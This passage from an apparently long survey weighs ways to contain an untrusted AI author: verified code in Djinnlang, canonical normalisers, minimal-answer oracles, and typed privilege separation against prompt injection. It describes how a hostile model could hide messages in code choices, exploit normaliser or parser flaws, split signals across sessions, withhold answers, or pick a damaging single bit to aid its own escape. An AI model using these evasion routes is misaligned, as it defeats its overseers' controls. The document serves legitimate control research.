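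1. **Unambiguity.** Suppose o₁ and o₂ are both acceptable. Since o₁ is in the list and o₂ is at least as large as everything in the list, o₁ ≤ o₂. By the same reasoning, o₂ ≤ o₁, so they are equal.
2. **Existence.** Every non-empty list of whole numbers has a largest element. The model can prove this by starting with a list of one number and adding the others one at a time.
3. **Implementation.** The model writes a function that actually finds the number, using any algorithm it likes, and the function must terminate.
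4. **Correctness.** The model proves that the function's answer meets the specification for every non-empty list.

Each line of the specification is necessary. Without `r in list`, any number larger than everything in the list would satisfy it, and the unambiguity proof would fail. Without the comparison, any element of the list would satisfy it. If the specification allowed empty lists, the existence proof would fail, since an empty list has no elements. An algorithm that gives a wrong answer for even one list fails at the fourth task, even if it passes a hundred tests.

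Larger functions can require two more kinds of proof. If the programmer promises further facts about a result, the model must prove that they follow from the specification. If a function calls another function that has preconditions, the model must prove that every call meets them.

The model can fill in only the empty bodies of the functions and proofs. Before each check, the translator regenerates the trusted definitions from the specification, in case somebody has altered them. It then searches the model's work for ways to bypass proof in Dafny, such as unproved assumptions, and confirms that every obligation still appears word for word. Dafny checks the proofs only after these steps, with a limit of 120 seconds for each obligation.

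Programmers can still use ambiguous descriptions, called relations in Djinnlang, as building blocks. One example is "a rearrangement of the list", since a list usually has many rearrangements. Also requiring ascending order leaves one answer for a list of whole numbers. A separate construct called a procedure handles actions such as printing, and its specification fixes their order.

The two proofs also expose some of the programmer's mistakes. Henniger and colleagues give the example of converting a number to text one digit at a time. If the programmer refers to the wrong position in the text, no rule may determine one of the characters, and the unambiguity proof fails. They therefore recommend stating the same fact in several ways, because a mistake in one will often contradict the others.

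### What two models proved

Henniger and colleagues tested Djinnlang on three programs. The first solves Sudoku puzzles. Since a faulty puzzle may have several solutions, its specification asks for the one that comes first in numerical order. The second compresses data in the LZ77 format using the fewest possible units. The third is a virtual machine that runs programs in a small language. The specifications have 70, 81 and 166 lines and produce 61, 63 and 132 obligations, 256 in all. A language model drafted the specifications, and the researchers checked them carefully.

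Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each worked on every program, using their developers' coding tools, Claude Code and Codex. Both proved all 256 obligations at the first attempt, though each revised its work during that attempt in response to errors the verifier reported. Each model then had one round to make its programs faster without losing the proofs. The table gives the cost and time for both stages.

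| Program | Fable 5.1, first version | Fable 5.1, speeding up | Astra, first version | Astra, speeding up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | $51, 1.8 hours | $36, 1.7 hours | $4.31, 13 minutes | $5.74, 7 minutes |
| LZ77 | $236, 6.3 hours | $84, 1.9 hours | $8.87, 23 minutes | $10.19, 8 minutes |
| Virtual machine | $73, 1.3 hours | $546, 12.1 hours | $3.02, 13 minutes | $7.37, 13 minutes |

The models worked on the three programs concurrently. Fable 5.1 finished in about 21 hours and cost $1,026, of which $360 was for the first versions. Astra finished in 33 minutes. Henniger and colleagues put Astra's total cost at $46.89, although the amounts they list for the separate stages add up to $39.50. The costs are estimates based on list prices, because the researchers used flat-rate subscriptions. They warn that the costs aren't directly comparable, because the Codex logs leave out a type of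 charge that accounts for most of the Claude figure.

Astra's first versions contained 949 lines of proof, compared with 3,923 for Fable 5.1, but Astra's programs ran much more slowly.

| Task | Fable 5.1, first version | Fable 5.1, sped up | Astra, first version | Astra, sped up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Sudoku puzzles | 0.65 | 0.13 | over 900 | 47.84 |
| Compressing 4 MB of text | 0.91 | 0.63 | crashed | 25.63 |
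| A billion steps of the virtual machine | 76.9 | 18.5 | 211.7 | 189.3 |

Astra's final Sudoku solver took almost 370 times as long as Fable 5.1's, although both had passed the same checks. It is more worrying that Astra's first LZ77 program crashed on all three compression tasks in the speed test. It ran out of stack memory, which programs use to keep track of unfinished function calls. The proof that the program always returns the right answer assumes that the computer has enough memory for it to finish.

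The largest test was the translator itself, which Henniger and colleagues wrote mostly in Djinnlang. They first had a language model write a temporary translator in Python and checked its output by hand. The real translator's specification has 4,088 lines and leads to 2,106 obligations. Astra met them with 4,715 lines of code and 31,823 lines of proof, or nearly seven lines of proof per line of code. This took several days and 1.4 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), which would have cost an estimated $1,950. The finished translator then reproduced its own obligations exactly and verified itself.

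The process exposed four bugs in that specification while the researchers were still drafting it. Each time, the model couldn't prove an obligation because the draft was wrong. This is encouraging, since these were real mistakes in a long specification. However, the method can only find mistakes that make an obligation unprovable, so we can't tell from these four bugs how many mistakes remained that left every obligation provable.

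These results show that current models can write code with proofs, at least for programs like these. The researchers chose three programs that are fairly elegant to specify, and both models had probably seen Sudoku solvers and LZ77 compressors in training, since they are standard exercises. Neither model was told to sneak anything past the verifier, so the evaluation didn't test the verifier against a hostile author.

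### What the proofs do not cover

Henniger and colleagues acknowledge that the specification leaves performance entirely to the model. This is often useful because models can be good at making code faster, but it also lets an untrusted author write a program that becomes extremely slow on inputs the author chooses. Such a program could bring down a service that depends on it, even though it is fully verified. The researchers plan to let programmers specify limits on running time.

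Timing also remains a side channel, since a verified program may take slightly longer for some secret keys than for others. Henniger and colleagues expect that these languages will still not cover code that is highly sensitive to timing.

Djinnlang doesn't support concurrency, where several parts of a program run at once and share data. The result may then depend on which part acts first, and the researchers call combining concurrency with unambiguity an open problem. The model may also find neither a proof nor a counterexample. The programmer then can't tell whether the specification is contradictory, the proof is difficult or the model is too weak. This didn't happen with any of the four programs.

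The guarantee also has a large trusted base, which includes the translator, Dafny, the two tools Dafny relies on (Boogie and Z3), the code that connects the program to the outside world, and any Dafny definitions the specification uses. Henniger and colleagues think people are generally right to trust verifiers, but they acknowledge that if one fails, nothing else restrains the model, because nobody is reading its code.

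Even when the whole trusted base works, the constraint determines only what a program returns, so the author can still write it in many ways. For example, Fable 5.1's first Sudoku solver had 303 lines of code and Astra's had 76.

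## The case for a single permitted form

Even when a proof establishes what a program returns, there are millions of ways to write the program, and its author can hide a message in the choice among them. The third proposal removes that choice by accepting only the canonical form. The user doesn't need to guess which encoding the author and a reader agreed on, or even suspect that a message exists.

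The AI can write its output in any form, because a program called a normaliser then converts it to the canonical form by fixed rules before anyone uses it.

### One spelling for data

The idea is easiest to apply to data. JSON, a common text format for records made up of named fields, allows the same record to be written in many ways. This causes trouble for digital signatures because a signature covers the exact bytes. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, 2020) therefore defines a single way to write each record. The document is informational, not an official internet standard, but several open-source programs implement it.

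One example is an address record with five fields: name, address, city, zip and state. Field order has no meaning in JSON, so an author could hide 6.9 bits by choosing among the 120 possible orders. The scheme prevents this by putting the fields in alphabetical order. It also deletes all spaces and line breaks between elements, which could otherwise carry a message of any length. It writes numbers in a single format, so 4.50 becomes 4.5 and 2e-3 becomes 0.002, and it replaces any letter written as a numeric code with the letter itself.

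The scheme keeps the order of items in a list, because that order often matters. Where it doesn't, a list of ten different items still has 3,628,800 possible orders, enough to hide 21.8 bits. The scheme also leaves the contents of text fields unchanged. Rundgren and colleagues mention a whole number stored as text, which could be "055" or "55", and a time with or without milliseconds. In each case both versions are canonical JSON, although a program that uses the record may treat them as equal. A normaliser can remove this freedom only if it has a description of what each field means.

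The result is harder to read. Rundgren and colleagues acknowledge that alphabetical order makes an address less clear and that a single long line is inconvenient for debugging. A trusted viewer can fix this by displaying the record in a more readable layout. The viewer's own rules determine that layout, so the author gains no room for a hidden message.

### Seven steps for source code

Source code offers far more choices than JSON, and a normaliser has to remove them in several steps.

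Defining a single permitted form starts with choosing which characters to permit. Unicode, the standard that gives every character in the world's writing systems a number, includes different letters that look identical and characters that are invisible. Leroy and Davis (2024) show in *Unicode Source Code Handling* how these can mislead a reviewer. One of their programs seems to set every entry in a table to zero but changes only the diagonal, because two variable names that look the same use letters from different alphabets. In another, an unusual line-break character makes a safety check look like working code, although the compiler treats the check as part of a comment.

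Allowing only basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation would prevent these tricks and messages in invisible characters, but readers would lose names, comments and text in most of the world's languages. Leroy and Davis advise against simply forbidding the invisible characters that control text direction, because they can help code with Hebrew or Arabic text display correctly. They prefer tools that remove unnecessary control characters and insert the right ones, along with warnings when two names look alike. The Latin-only rule makes more sense for an AI author whose readers all work in English.

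Layout comes next, meaning spaces, indentation and line breaks. Gofmt, the formatter supplied with the Go language, parses a program and prints it in a standard layout with almost no options. Go programmers are used to this layout, so they lose little beyond hand-arranged spacing. But gofmt keeps many of the author's line breaks and single blank lines, so its output isn't fully canonical, and each place where a blank line is optional can still carry one hidden bit.

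The third step fixes the order of keys in data and of imports, the lines that name outside packages. The order of ten imports can hide 21.8 bits, the same as the order of a ten-item list. Sorting removes any grouping that helped readers. It isn't always safe to sort imports, because importing a package in Python can run code, and a new order may change what the program does. A normaliser can also sort independent statements, but only after confirming that none of them affects another.

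Number formats are a smaller matter. Many languages let an author write a million as 1000000, 1_000_000 or 0xF4240, and a normaliser converts these to one form. Readers lose the separators that make long numbers legible and the notation that makes bit patterns obvious. The normaliser must also preserve the exact value. The JSON scheme can't preserve numbers that need more precision than its 64-bit format provides, so Rundgren and colleagues recommend storing them as text, which again lets an author write the same number as "55" or "055".

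Local names matter more. The normaliser can replace them with v1, v2 and so on, in order of appearance, which removes 20 of the 26.2 bits in the function that finds the largest number. Reviewers probably lose more from this than from any other change, since a good name explains what a variable is for. But renaming helps expose lookalike letters, because two variables whose names look the same might become v3 and v5. Names that other programs rely on have to stay, so the user should choose them in advance. A second tool could add readable names afterwards, but if that tool is an AI model, the user has to trust its choices too.

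Comments can hold any text, so the normaliser deletes them. A one-sentence comment could carry more hidden data than all the names in a short function. Reviewers lose the author's explanations, though an untrusted author might have written those to mislead them. Some comments are instructions to tools, such as those that specify which operating systems a Go file is for, so the normaliser needs a short list of exceptions.

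The last step removes unreachable code, which can never run and so could contain almost anything. This also deletes features that programmers have switched off for later and checks that guard against future mistakes. The normaliser has to leave a backdoor in, because its code can run, even if its trigger is rare.

These steps affect one another. Deleting unreachable code might remove v2 and leave a gap between v1 and v3, and the gap would carry information. The normaliser should therefore repeat the steps until nothing changes.

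Normalising can also change what a program does. Leroy and Davis describe a program with two counters whose names contain the letter é. One name stores it as a single character and the other as an e followed by an accent. The program works if the compiler treats the names as different. If the language merges the two spellings, the program mixes up the counters and always reports a total of zero. An untrusted author could exploit a careless normaliser by writing a program that is harmless until the normaliser rewrites it. Tests, reviews and proofs should therefore apply to the normalised text, which is what the user will run.

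### Reprinting instead of checking

The strongest form of normaliser parses the author's text into a tree, discards the text and prints new text from the tree. The tree stores `a + b` as a sum with two parts and has no place to record the spaces around the plus sign. The recipient gets only the trusted printer's output, though this still includes any names and text from the author that the tree has to keep.

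A checker, by contrast, inspects the original bytes and passes them on unchanged. GCSB's *Content Filtering*, part of New Zealand's rules for government systems, requires such checks on classified networks. Its examples include confirming that numeric fields contain only numbers, that text has an acceptable length, and that a document fits a strict template. These checks limit which values are allowed, but the same value can still be written in any way that meets the limits.

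A stricter checker could reject anything that isn't already in canonical form, which would leave the author no more freedom than reprinting does. But if the checker's programmer forgets an obscure feature of the format, hidden content that uses the feature may get through. Reprinting avoids this problem because a printer can't produce a feature that nobody programmed it to print.

Checkers for complicated formats can also have flaws. Everfox warns that a detailed PDF checker might mishandle unusual data and let an attacker take control of the checker. Everfox sells software that rebuilds files, so it has an interest in this argument. Rebuilding a PDF also requires parsing it, so rebuilding alone doesn't avoid the problem.

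The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) addresses this with a pattern for importing data that separates transformation from verification. As the supplier's brochure *Secure UK government networks & systems* summarises it, one component transforms a complex file into a simple format, and another verifies the syntax and meaning of the result. A malicious file may take over the first component, but the second only has to process the simple format, so it can be much smaller. According to Glasswall's *Boost your Hardsec deployments with turbocharged, zero-trust CDR file protection*, the pattern requires hardware to verify every file that crosses a trust boundary. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* notes that defence and intelligence agencies have long used equipment of this general kind to move data between networks of different security levels.

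To prevent hidden messages, the simple format also has to be canonical. If it allows several spellings of the same content, a transformer under an attacker's control could encode a message in its choice of spelling and still pass verification.

Compiling the same source twice can also produce different files, because compilers may record the time, the folder or the order in which they read the source files. Reproducible builds remove these variations, so anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets a bit-for-bit identical file. The user can then discard the AI's compiled program and build one from the normalised source, or compare the two. Neither approach would expose an altered compiler like Thompson's if everyone used it.

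### Parsers as targets

The parser is the most exposed part of any normaliser because it reads whatever the untrusted author wrote. Researchers in language-theoretic security (LangSec), a field that studies this problem, treat a program's valid inputs as a formal language and argue that the program should recognise an input completely before acting on it. Otherwise, attackers can combine the parser's bugs and side effects into a kind of accidental programming language and use their input as a program in it.

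Von Hippel and Miyazono (2025) apply this to language models in *AI Security is a LangSec Problem*. Developers increasingly ask models for structured output, which is data in a fixed format that other software can read. One company that routes requests to models told Von Hippel and Miyazono that about 21.2 per cent of its customers' requests involved structured output. In their survey of five start-up founders, which they call anecdotal, four used structured output or a specialised language, and one had written a custom parser.

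Von Hippel and Miyazono warn that parsers for model output will become targets. Developers tend to add features to these parsers as customers ask for them, without much thought for security, and usually run them alongside the main application with no isolation. An attacker could send a request that leads the model to produce malformed data that exploits a flaw in the parser. They mainly have outside attackers in mind, but an untrusted model is in a better position because it can write the malformed data directly.

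They recommend strict types for structured output and mention tools that let a model generate only text that fits a given grammar. They also want a parser to return a clear error message so that the model can repair its output. This helps honest models, but it also gives an untrusted one feedback on how the parser behaves. A user worried about this could limit the number of attempts or return only a fixed message.

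Parsers that each work as intended can still create a security flaw if they interpret the same input differently. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (Iammongkol, Huang and Eyers, 2026) lists flaws in commercial security gateways. In one product, two layers of software normalised web addresses differently, which let attackers bypass the login. Another vendor had a flaw of this type in 2018 and a related one in the same component seven years later. A normaliser for AI output has the same weakness if the program that receives the normalised text interprets it differently.

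Iammongkol and colleagues respond with a parser proved correct by computer. They describe the permitted input in 245 lines, from which a tool generates about 4,000 lines of C. Every decision about a request depends on a block of exactly 75 bytes, and different requests and policies always produce different blocks. In return, users have to accept a policy language with only eight slots for rules and no wildcards for matching groups of web addresses.

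The format also shows why reprinting is safer than checking. Two of the 75 bytes exist only for technical reasons, and the validator ignores their values. If an untrusted author wrote the block directly, it could hide 16 bits in those bytes and still pass every check. In the actual design, trusted code builds the block and sets both bytes to zero.

### What watermarks show

The best measurements of how much hidden information survives rewriting come from research on watermarks in AI-written code. *SynMark* measures how many of a watermark's 8 bits a detector reads correctly after various edits to short Python functions. Guessing would get 50 per cent right. The table shows the results for the model OpenCoder.

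| Edit | SynMark, bits correct | Best rival, bits correct | Estimated information left in SynMark's 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.3% | 77.7% | 2.3 bits |
| Renaming variables | 77.6% | 71.5% | 1.9 bits |
| One to three structural rewrites | 64.2% | 60.7% | 0.5 bits |
| Adding dead code | 79.7% | 77.0% | 2.2 bits |
| Adding comments | 79.6% | 76.4% | 2.2 bits |

The last column is an estimate from Shannon's theory. If the detector reads each bit correctly with probability p and its errors are independent, each bit conveys 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits of information. On this estimate, renaming variables removes less than a fifth of the information, because the watermark is also in other parts of the code. Structural rewriting, which changes loops, conditions and declarations, removes about four fifths. With two other models, SynMark's detector still read 82 and 84 per cent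 of the bits correctly after the researchers had renamed every variable.

*CLASP* (2025), which uses a language model to embed its watermark, also found that both its own method and rival ones become less accurate as an attacker renames more variables and makes more structural changes.

A user might instead ask another language model to rewrite the code completely. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RoCoMark*, designed a 4-bit watermark to withstand this, training it in rounds against a model that repeatedly searched for better ways to remove it. After rewriting by five language models, which changed names, expressions and control flow, the detector still read 75.3 per cent of the bits correctly. By the same formula, that amounts to about 0.8 of the 4 bits.

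Other watermarks are much more fragile. Many work by making the choice of each piece of code depend partly on the few pieces before it. *Disappearing Ink* (2025) tested three such watermarks against obfuscators, tools that make code hard to understand without changing what it does. The detectors did little better than chance. The paper also proves that, under an assumption its experiments support, a detector flags watermarked code after obfuscation about as often as it wrongly flags ordinary code.

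Watermarks are only a proxy for a hostile author, mainly because their designers usually don't know which edits to expect. *Is The Watermarking Of LLM-Generated Code Robust?* (2024), for example, inserted dead code and print statements at random places. A normaliser follows fixed rules, so an author that knows them can test which of its choices survive and encode the message only in those. The reader will then recover the message without errors. Low survival rates in these studies therefore don't show that a normaliser would remove a deliberate message.

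A hostile author also has more options than a watermark designer. It can spread a message over many artifacts, and it may need to send only a single bit. But watermark designers build the embedding method and the detector together and give both the same secret key, while an AI system may have had no chance to agree on a code with its reader.

Watermarking can also make the code worse. DeepSeek-Coder solved 34.8 per cent of the test problems without a watermark, 27.0 per cent with SynMark and between 2.4 and 16.5 per cent with the four other watermarking methods. A similar drop might help a user notice an author that hid messages in the same way, but a capable author could avoid it by choosing among programs it already knew to be correct.

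### Why no normaliser is complete

A perfect normaliser would give two programs the same text exactly when they behave the same way. No such normaliser can exist for a general programming language. For any program P, we can write a program Q that runs P, ignores its result and returns 0. If P eventually finishes, Q behaves like a one-line program that just returns 0. If P runs forever, so does Q. Anyone with a perfect normaliser could therefore find out whether P finishes by normalising both programs and comparing the results. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer this question for every program.

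A normaliser can still recognise many equivalent programs, and complete normalisation is possible in some restricted settings. If a function has few enough possible inputs to list, a table of its output for each one is a canonical form. An access rule with 20 yes-or-no inputs needs a table of about a million entries, which is manageable. With 64 such inputs, it would need more than 18 quintillion.

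A normaliser for ordinary code does not convert all programs that do the same thing into one form. It still lets the author choose among the three algorithms for finding the largest number, for example. A programmer could add a rule that replaces all three with one, but such rules cover only the equivalences somebody has thought of. Zhang and colleagues describe the space of rewrites that preserve a program's function as "effectively unbounded".

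## The case for asking only for minimal answers

A normaliser can't remove the AI system's choice between algorithms, but a user can avoid offering that choice by never asking for a program. Under the fourth proposal, the user asks the system only for a choice from a short list, a number within a set range, or a yes or no. Ordinary software that the user already trusts does everything else. To find the largest number in a list, the system would return only its position, such as "seventh", and trusted code would look up the number.

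A minimal answer has no names, comments or layout in which to hide a message. It can't contain a backdoor either, because nobody runs it. But the user depends on the AI system for every new list, and the system can answer correctly for months and then deliberately give a wrong answer for an important list.

### Counting the answers

By the log₂ N measure, an answer with k permitted values carries at most log₂ k bits, and n such answers carry at most n log₂ k. A field with five options carries at most about 2.3 bits. A thousand yes-or-no answers carry at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, which is enough for 125 characters of plain text.

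A count of the possible outputs has to include everything the reader can observe. If the system may also refuse to answer, a yes-or-no question has three outcomes and carries up to 1.6 bits. If the system decides when to answer, the delay can carry more. Trusted software can remove both channels by releasing every answer at a fixed time and filling in a default when none arrives. The capacity of a numeric answer depends on its range. A score from 0 to 10 carries at most 3.5 bits, while an ordinary 64-bit whole number can hold eight characters of text.

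The amount of data an AI can hide also grows with use. A function that finds the largest number can hide up to 26.2 bits, but the AI writes it only once. An answer that gives a position in a list of ten can hide up to 3.3 bits each time, so eight answers can hide more than the function. A system that makes one yes-or-no decision per second could send 10.8 kilobytes of hidden data a day.

### Oracles

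The idea predates today's language models. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) analysed an Oracle AI, which acts in the world only by answering questions. They concluded that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges. An oracle that answers in free text can try to persuade or deceive its users, so some later proposals also restricted the answers.

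Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, defined the problem of confining an AI system and proposed a protocol that might delay the harm from a superintelligent one. In a later essay, *The AI containment problem*, he considers permanent confinement unlikely and hopes only to give researchers more time. The protocol allows only "safe questions", which a person could answer without the AI's help. For example, a scientist has two possible cures for cancer that seem equally likely to work, and each would take three years to develop and test. The AI says which to try first. Its answer is a single bit, and a wrong answer delays the cure by three years.

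A hostile system would name the wrong cure every time. If exactly one of the cures works, the average delay would be three years, compared with 18 months if the scientist chose by coin toss. The answer can do real harm, but the scientist knows the worst case before asking. Knowing the worst case in advance is more useful than keeping the answer small, though it's hard to find important questions where this is possible.

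The protocol also needs protection against side channels. Yampolskiy mentions a system that sends Morse code by controlling its processor's cooling fan, which no limit on the official answers would prevent.

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) contains the most detailed proposal, the low-bandwidth oracle. It assumes that the system is arbitrarily intelligent, wants to escape, and knows at least one output that would get it released. The user therefore gives the system a list of permitted answers that excludes any such output. One way to make the list is to estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones. In the extreme case, the system can answer only yes or no.

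Armstrong and O'Rourke also require the system to optimize only for the reward for its current answer. For example, it might predict which company's shares will rise most in the coming week and receive a reward based on how that company ranked. A system that optimized for later rewards could give a series of answers that were each harmless but dangerous in combination.

Splitting a question between two oracles can defeat a limit on answer length. Suppose the user considers any message of up to five bits safe, but has a question with 1,024 possible answers, which needs ten bits. The user could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest. If the user can check the first half on its own, this is safe, because the first oracle gets its reward and shuts down before the second one starts. If the user can check only the complete answer, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous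 message. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that answers that are safe individually may not be safe in pairs.

### Answers that make themselves true

Some predictions come true because people hear them. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) warns that an oracle with a lot of freedom to phrase its answer may choose a wording that makes the answer self-fulfilling. Limiting the answer to a short list reduces this freedom but doesn't remove it, since naming a company may be enough to raise its share price.

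Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking a low-bandwidth oracle only questions whose best answer stays the same after people hear it. For other questions, they offer the counterfactual oracle. Occasionally, at random, the system's answer goes unseen by anyone to an automatic judge, which rewards accuracy once the outcome is known. The system gets no reward when people read its answer, so it gains nothing by influencing them. It does best by predicting what would happen if nobody saw its prediction.

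They tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people saw a prediction, the company earned 70 per cent of what it would have earned otherwise, plus 60 per cent of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a public prediction of 6. The network learned to predict perfectly what companies would earn if nobody saw its predictions, but its public predictions stayed wrong. A system rewarded for the accuracy of its public predictions would have said 10.5 for the same company, because the company would then have earned 10.5 (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5).

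This design relies on the system's incentives for safety and doesn't limit the length of the answers. The user therefore has to know that the reward really motivates the system. Limiting the number of options works without that knowledge, so it is better suited to an untrusted author.

### Answers that a program can check

Yudkowsky's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* uses an imagined conversation to reach an even narrower design. Alice suggests building an AI that only answers questions. Bob replies that its safety would depend on whether its designers could give it the stable goal of doing nothing else, which is difficult to formalize. The conversation ends with a system that handles only proofs in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the standard foundation of mathematics.

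A proof can be long enough to hide a long message. But a proof checker can read it in the user's place, delete it, and report only whether it was valid. The user then learns one bit. If the checker works, the AI system can't get an unprovable statement reported as proved, but it can still withhold a proof it has found.

Few practical questions take the form of a theorem. A commenter on a later forum proposal for controlling an untrusted system agreed that asking for a proof was probably safe, but objected that formal proofs wouldn't be enough to change the world's situation.

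### Narrowing the request at random

In the forum proposal *How to safely use an optimizer*, Fischer (2024) argues that users can ask for longer outputs if they add an arbitrary extra condition that few outputs meet. Suppose S possible outputs would satisfy the user and D of these are dangerous. The user picks a random hash function, which assigns each possible output a number from 0 to m − 1, and accepts only outputs numbered 0. About S/m satisfactory outputs remain, and the chance that any dangerous one remains is at most D/m. The method therefore needs an m that is much larger than D but smaller than S.

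For example, suppose there are 2⁴⁰ satisfactory outputs, 2¹⁰ of them are dangerous, and m is 2³⁰. About 1,024 satisfactory outputs remain, so the room for a message falls from 40 bits to 10. The chance that any of those left is dangerous is at most about one in a million. The system has to search much harder for an acceptable output, but the user can easily check the one it finds.

The argument works only if dangerous outputs are rare. Fischer expects them to be, because an output has to be highly optimized to serve a hidden goal, and he told a commenter that backdoors relying on compiler bugs should be very rare among valid programs. A backdoor in plain logic may not be rare. An author can write each algorithm for finding the largest number in about 25 million ways by varying the names and the order of statements. If the tests don't expose the fourth algorithm, which is wrong for one particular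 list, it accounts for a quarter of roughly 100 million acceptable programs. With m at about a million, about 96 programs would remain, and about 24 of them would contain the backdoor.

Choosing m is also difficult because nobody knows S or D. If the system returns nothing, the user may conclude that the condition was too strict and lower m. Fischer warns that a deceptive system could withhold answers until m is low enough for a dangerous one to qualify. He suggests comparing several systems and retraining or scrapping any caught doing this, but that fails if all sufficiently capable systems follow the same strategy.

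### Restricted data types in AI agents

Developers can already apply the same principle to agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as email and web browsers. The usual concern is prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions that a stranger has planted in text it reads. One defence splits the agent into a quarantined model, which reads the untrusted text but can't act, and a privileged model, which acts without reading the text. This rules out jobs in which the action depends on the text. For example, the privileged model can't fix a bug if it has no access to the contents of the bug report.

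Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, let the quarantined model send the privileged model only four types of data: whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values, and choices from a set of options that the developer has vetted. It can combine several values in one record, but it can't send free text. They reason that a command needs free text, and they cap the length of lists so that nobody can spell out a command in numbers.

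They built three agents this way. In the shopping agent, the quarantined model reads each product review and returns two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. The privileged model receives the median of each score and the number of reviews, so a single planted review has little influence. In the calendar agent, the quarantined model turns emails into a list of meeting times from a fixed set of hourly slots.

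Bug fixing needs a more detailed record. The quarantined model picks one of 52 bug categories and one of three difficulty levels. It then lists suspicious regions of code, giving each a file number, a first and last line, and one of eight roles. A planner uses this record to write three possible plans in plain language. A judge that has seen the bug report returns only the number of the best plan, and the privileged model carries out that plan on a clean copy of the code.

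Jacob and colleagues compared each agent with an ordinary version that read the untrusted text directly. The shopping test had 500 requests, the calendar test 100 pairs of people, and the bug-fixing test 180 real issues from open-source projects.

| Agent | Model | Tasks done, ordinary | Tasks done, restricted | Attacks that worked, ordinary | Attacks that worked, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
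| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The restriction did not measurably reduce the agent's performance in the first two jobs, where a few numbers or times contain almost everything it needs. In bug fixing, the agent lost about a third of its successes, which Jacob and colleagues attribute to the importance of the natural-language description in real bug reports. The absence of successful attacks is weaker evidence than it seems, since each test used a single fixed attack text. The design is better evidence, because it gives an injected sentence no route to the privileged model.

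The design protects against outside attackers, but an untrusted model is a harder case. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could still get the quarantined model to return misleading values, and a hostile model could do this without any attacker. It could rate a bad product 10 or point to the wrong file. The calendar agent also copies a free-text description of the meeting into the user's calendar. The privileged model can't read this text, but the user can, so it could carry a message of any length to them.

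The privileged model also still writes the patch as ordinary code. If it is a copy of the quarantined model with the same hidden aims, the two might agree that a certain line number means "add a backdoor", though an honest model would not read the number as an instruction. The bug record has plenty of room for such a signal. In a project with 2,000 files of 1,000 lines each, its five regions and two general fields could carry about 172 bits. If the quarantined model is untrusted, the privileged role has to go to conventional software or to a model that the user has separate reasons to trust.

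### The wrong answer in one bit

A limit on bits doesn't stop the AI from giving the one answer that does the most damage. In the comments on Fischer's post, gwern imagines an AI that plans a cancer research project and has to choose between two respectable database programs, one of which has a history of weak default passwords. The AI always picks that one, because somebody will then probably break in and steal a copy of the AI. Another commenter objected that this is an unusually important bit, and that choosing it takes far more than one bit of freedom in Fischer's scheme, where chance decides which plans remain. The objection is fair for Fischer's scheme, but it doesn't apply when a user asks the AI directly which database to use.

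As a precaution, the user can ask the same question several times, reordering the options or using different systems, and have trusted software pass on only the majority answer. With k options, that answer carries at most log₂ k bits, however many times the user asks. Majority voting works well against random mistakes, but a hostile system can repeat the same lie, as in gwern's example, where every plan recommends the same database. Systems from different developers give better protection because they would have to arrive at the same lie without communicating.

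Restricting output gives much stronger protection when the answer can be checked. Suppose the user wants the prime factors of a large number, in ascending order. Finding them can be extremely hard, but trusted software can multiply them and test that each is prime. Only one answer passes, so the system can only choose whether to give it. *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* (Carlson, 2021) proposes extending this to more capable systems with interactive proofs, in which a weaker party tests a stronger party's claim through a series of questions. If each round exposes a false claim at least half the time, a false claim has less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving 20 rounds. But someone first has to state the claim in mathematical form, and nobody knows how to do that for a claim such as "this is the better database".

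Small answers can also add up to a large one. A user who asks "Is the first bit 1?" and repeats the question for each later bit can extract a whole program from a system that answers only yes or no. The limit on n therefore matters as much as the limit on k. One commenter on Fischer's post thought a system might be able to conquer the world with about a kilobyte of yes-or-no signals, sent by choosing which of about 8,000 questions to answer. Fischer agreed, and added that the total could be larger if the system tricked people into asking more questions or relaxing the conditions.

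A user can write a fixed number of questions in advance, so that no answer affects the next question, and reset the system after each answer. *Strategies for an unfriendly oracle AI with reset button* (Häggström, 2018) studies an oracle of this kind, first proposed by the philosopher Toby Ord, that answers only yes or no. A reset erases the system's memory of what it has sent, but a system that can predict its own behaviour might still split a message across sessions, for instance by using each question's subject to choose which part to send.

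The remaining difficulty is that somebody has to write the list of options. If an AI writes it, that AI could hide a payload in the list instead of the answer. Jacob and colleagues needed considerable testing to arrive at a workable record for bug reports, and an AI model still wrote the patches. Minimal answers suit jobs such as sorting applications, ranking products or choosing a meeting time, where conventional software can easily act on the result, but they don't suit writing a new program, because no short list of answers will contain it.

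## The case for restricting what code can do instead of how it is written

A user who needs a new program has to accept code from the AI system. On the rival view, that code can take any form as long as it can't act directly. *Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects* (Hu, Goel and Bindschaedler, 2026) makes the fullest case for this view. It defines an effect as an operation that changes something outside the program, such as writing to a disk or sending a packet. Under this scheme, AI-written code can only propose effects. A mediator, which is a fixed program that people wrote by hand, carries out a proposed effect only if the specification allows it at that moment.

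Security engineers call a component of this kind a reference monitor, a term that *Science of Security Historical Perspective* traces to Anderson in 1972.

### Code that models write again and again

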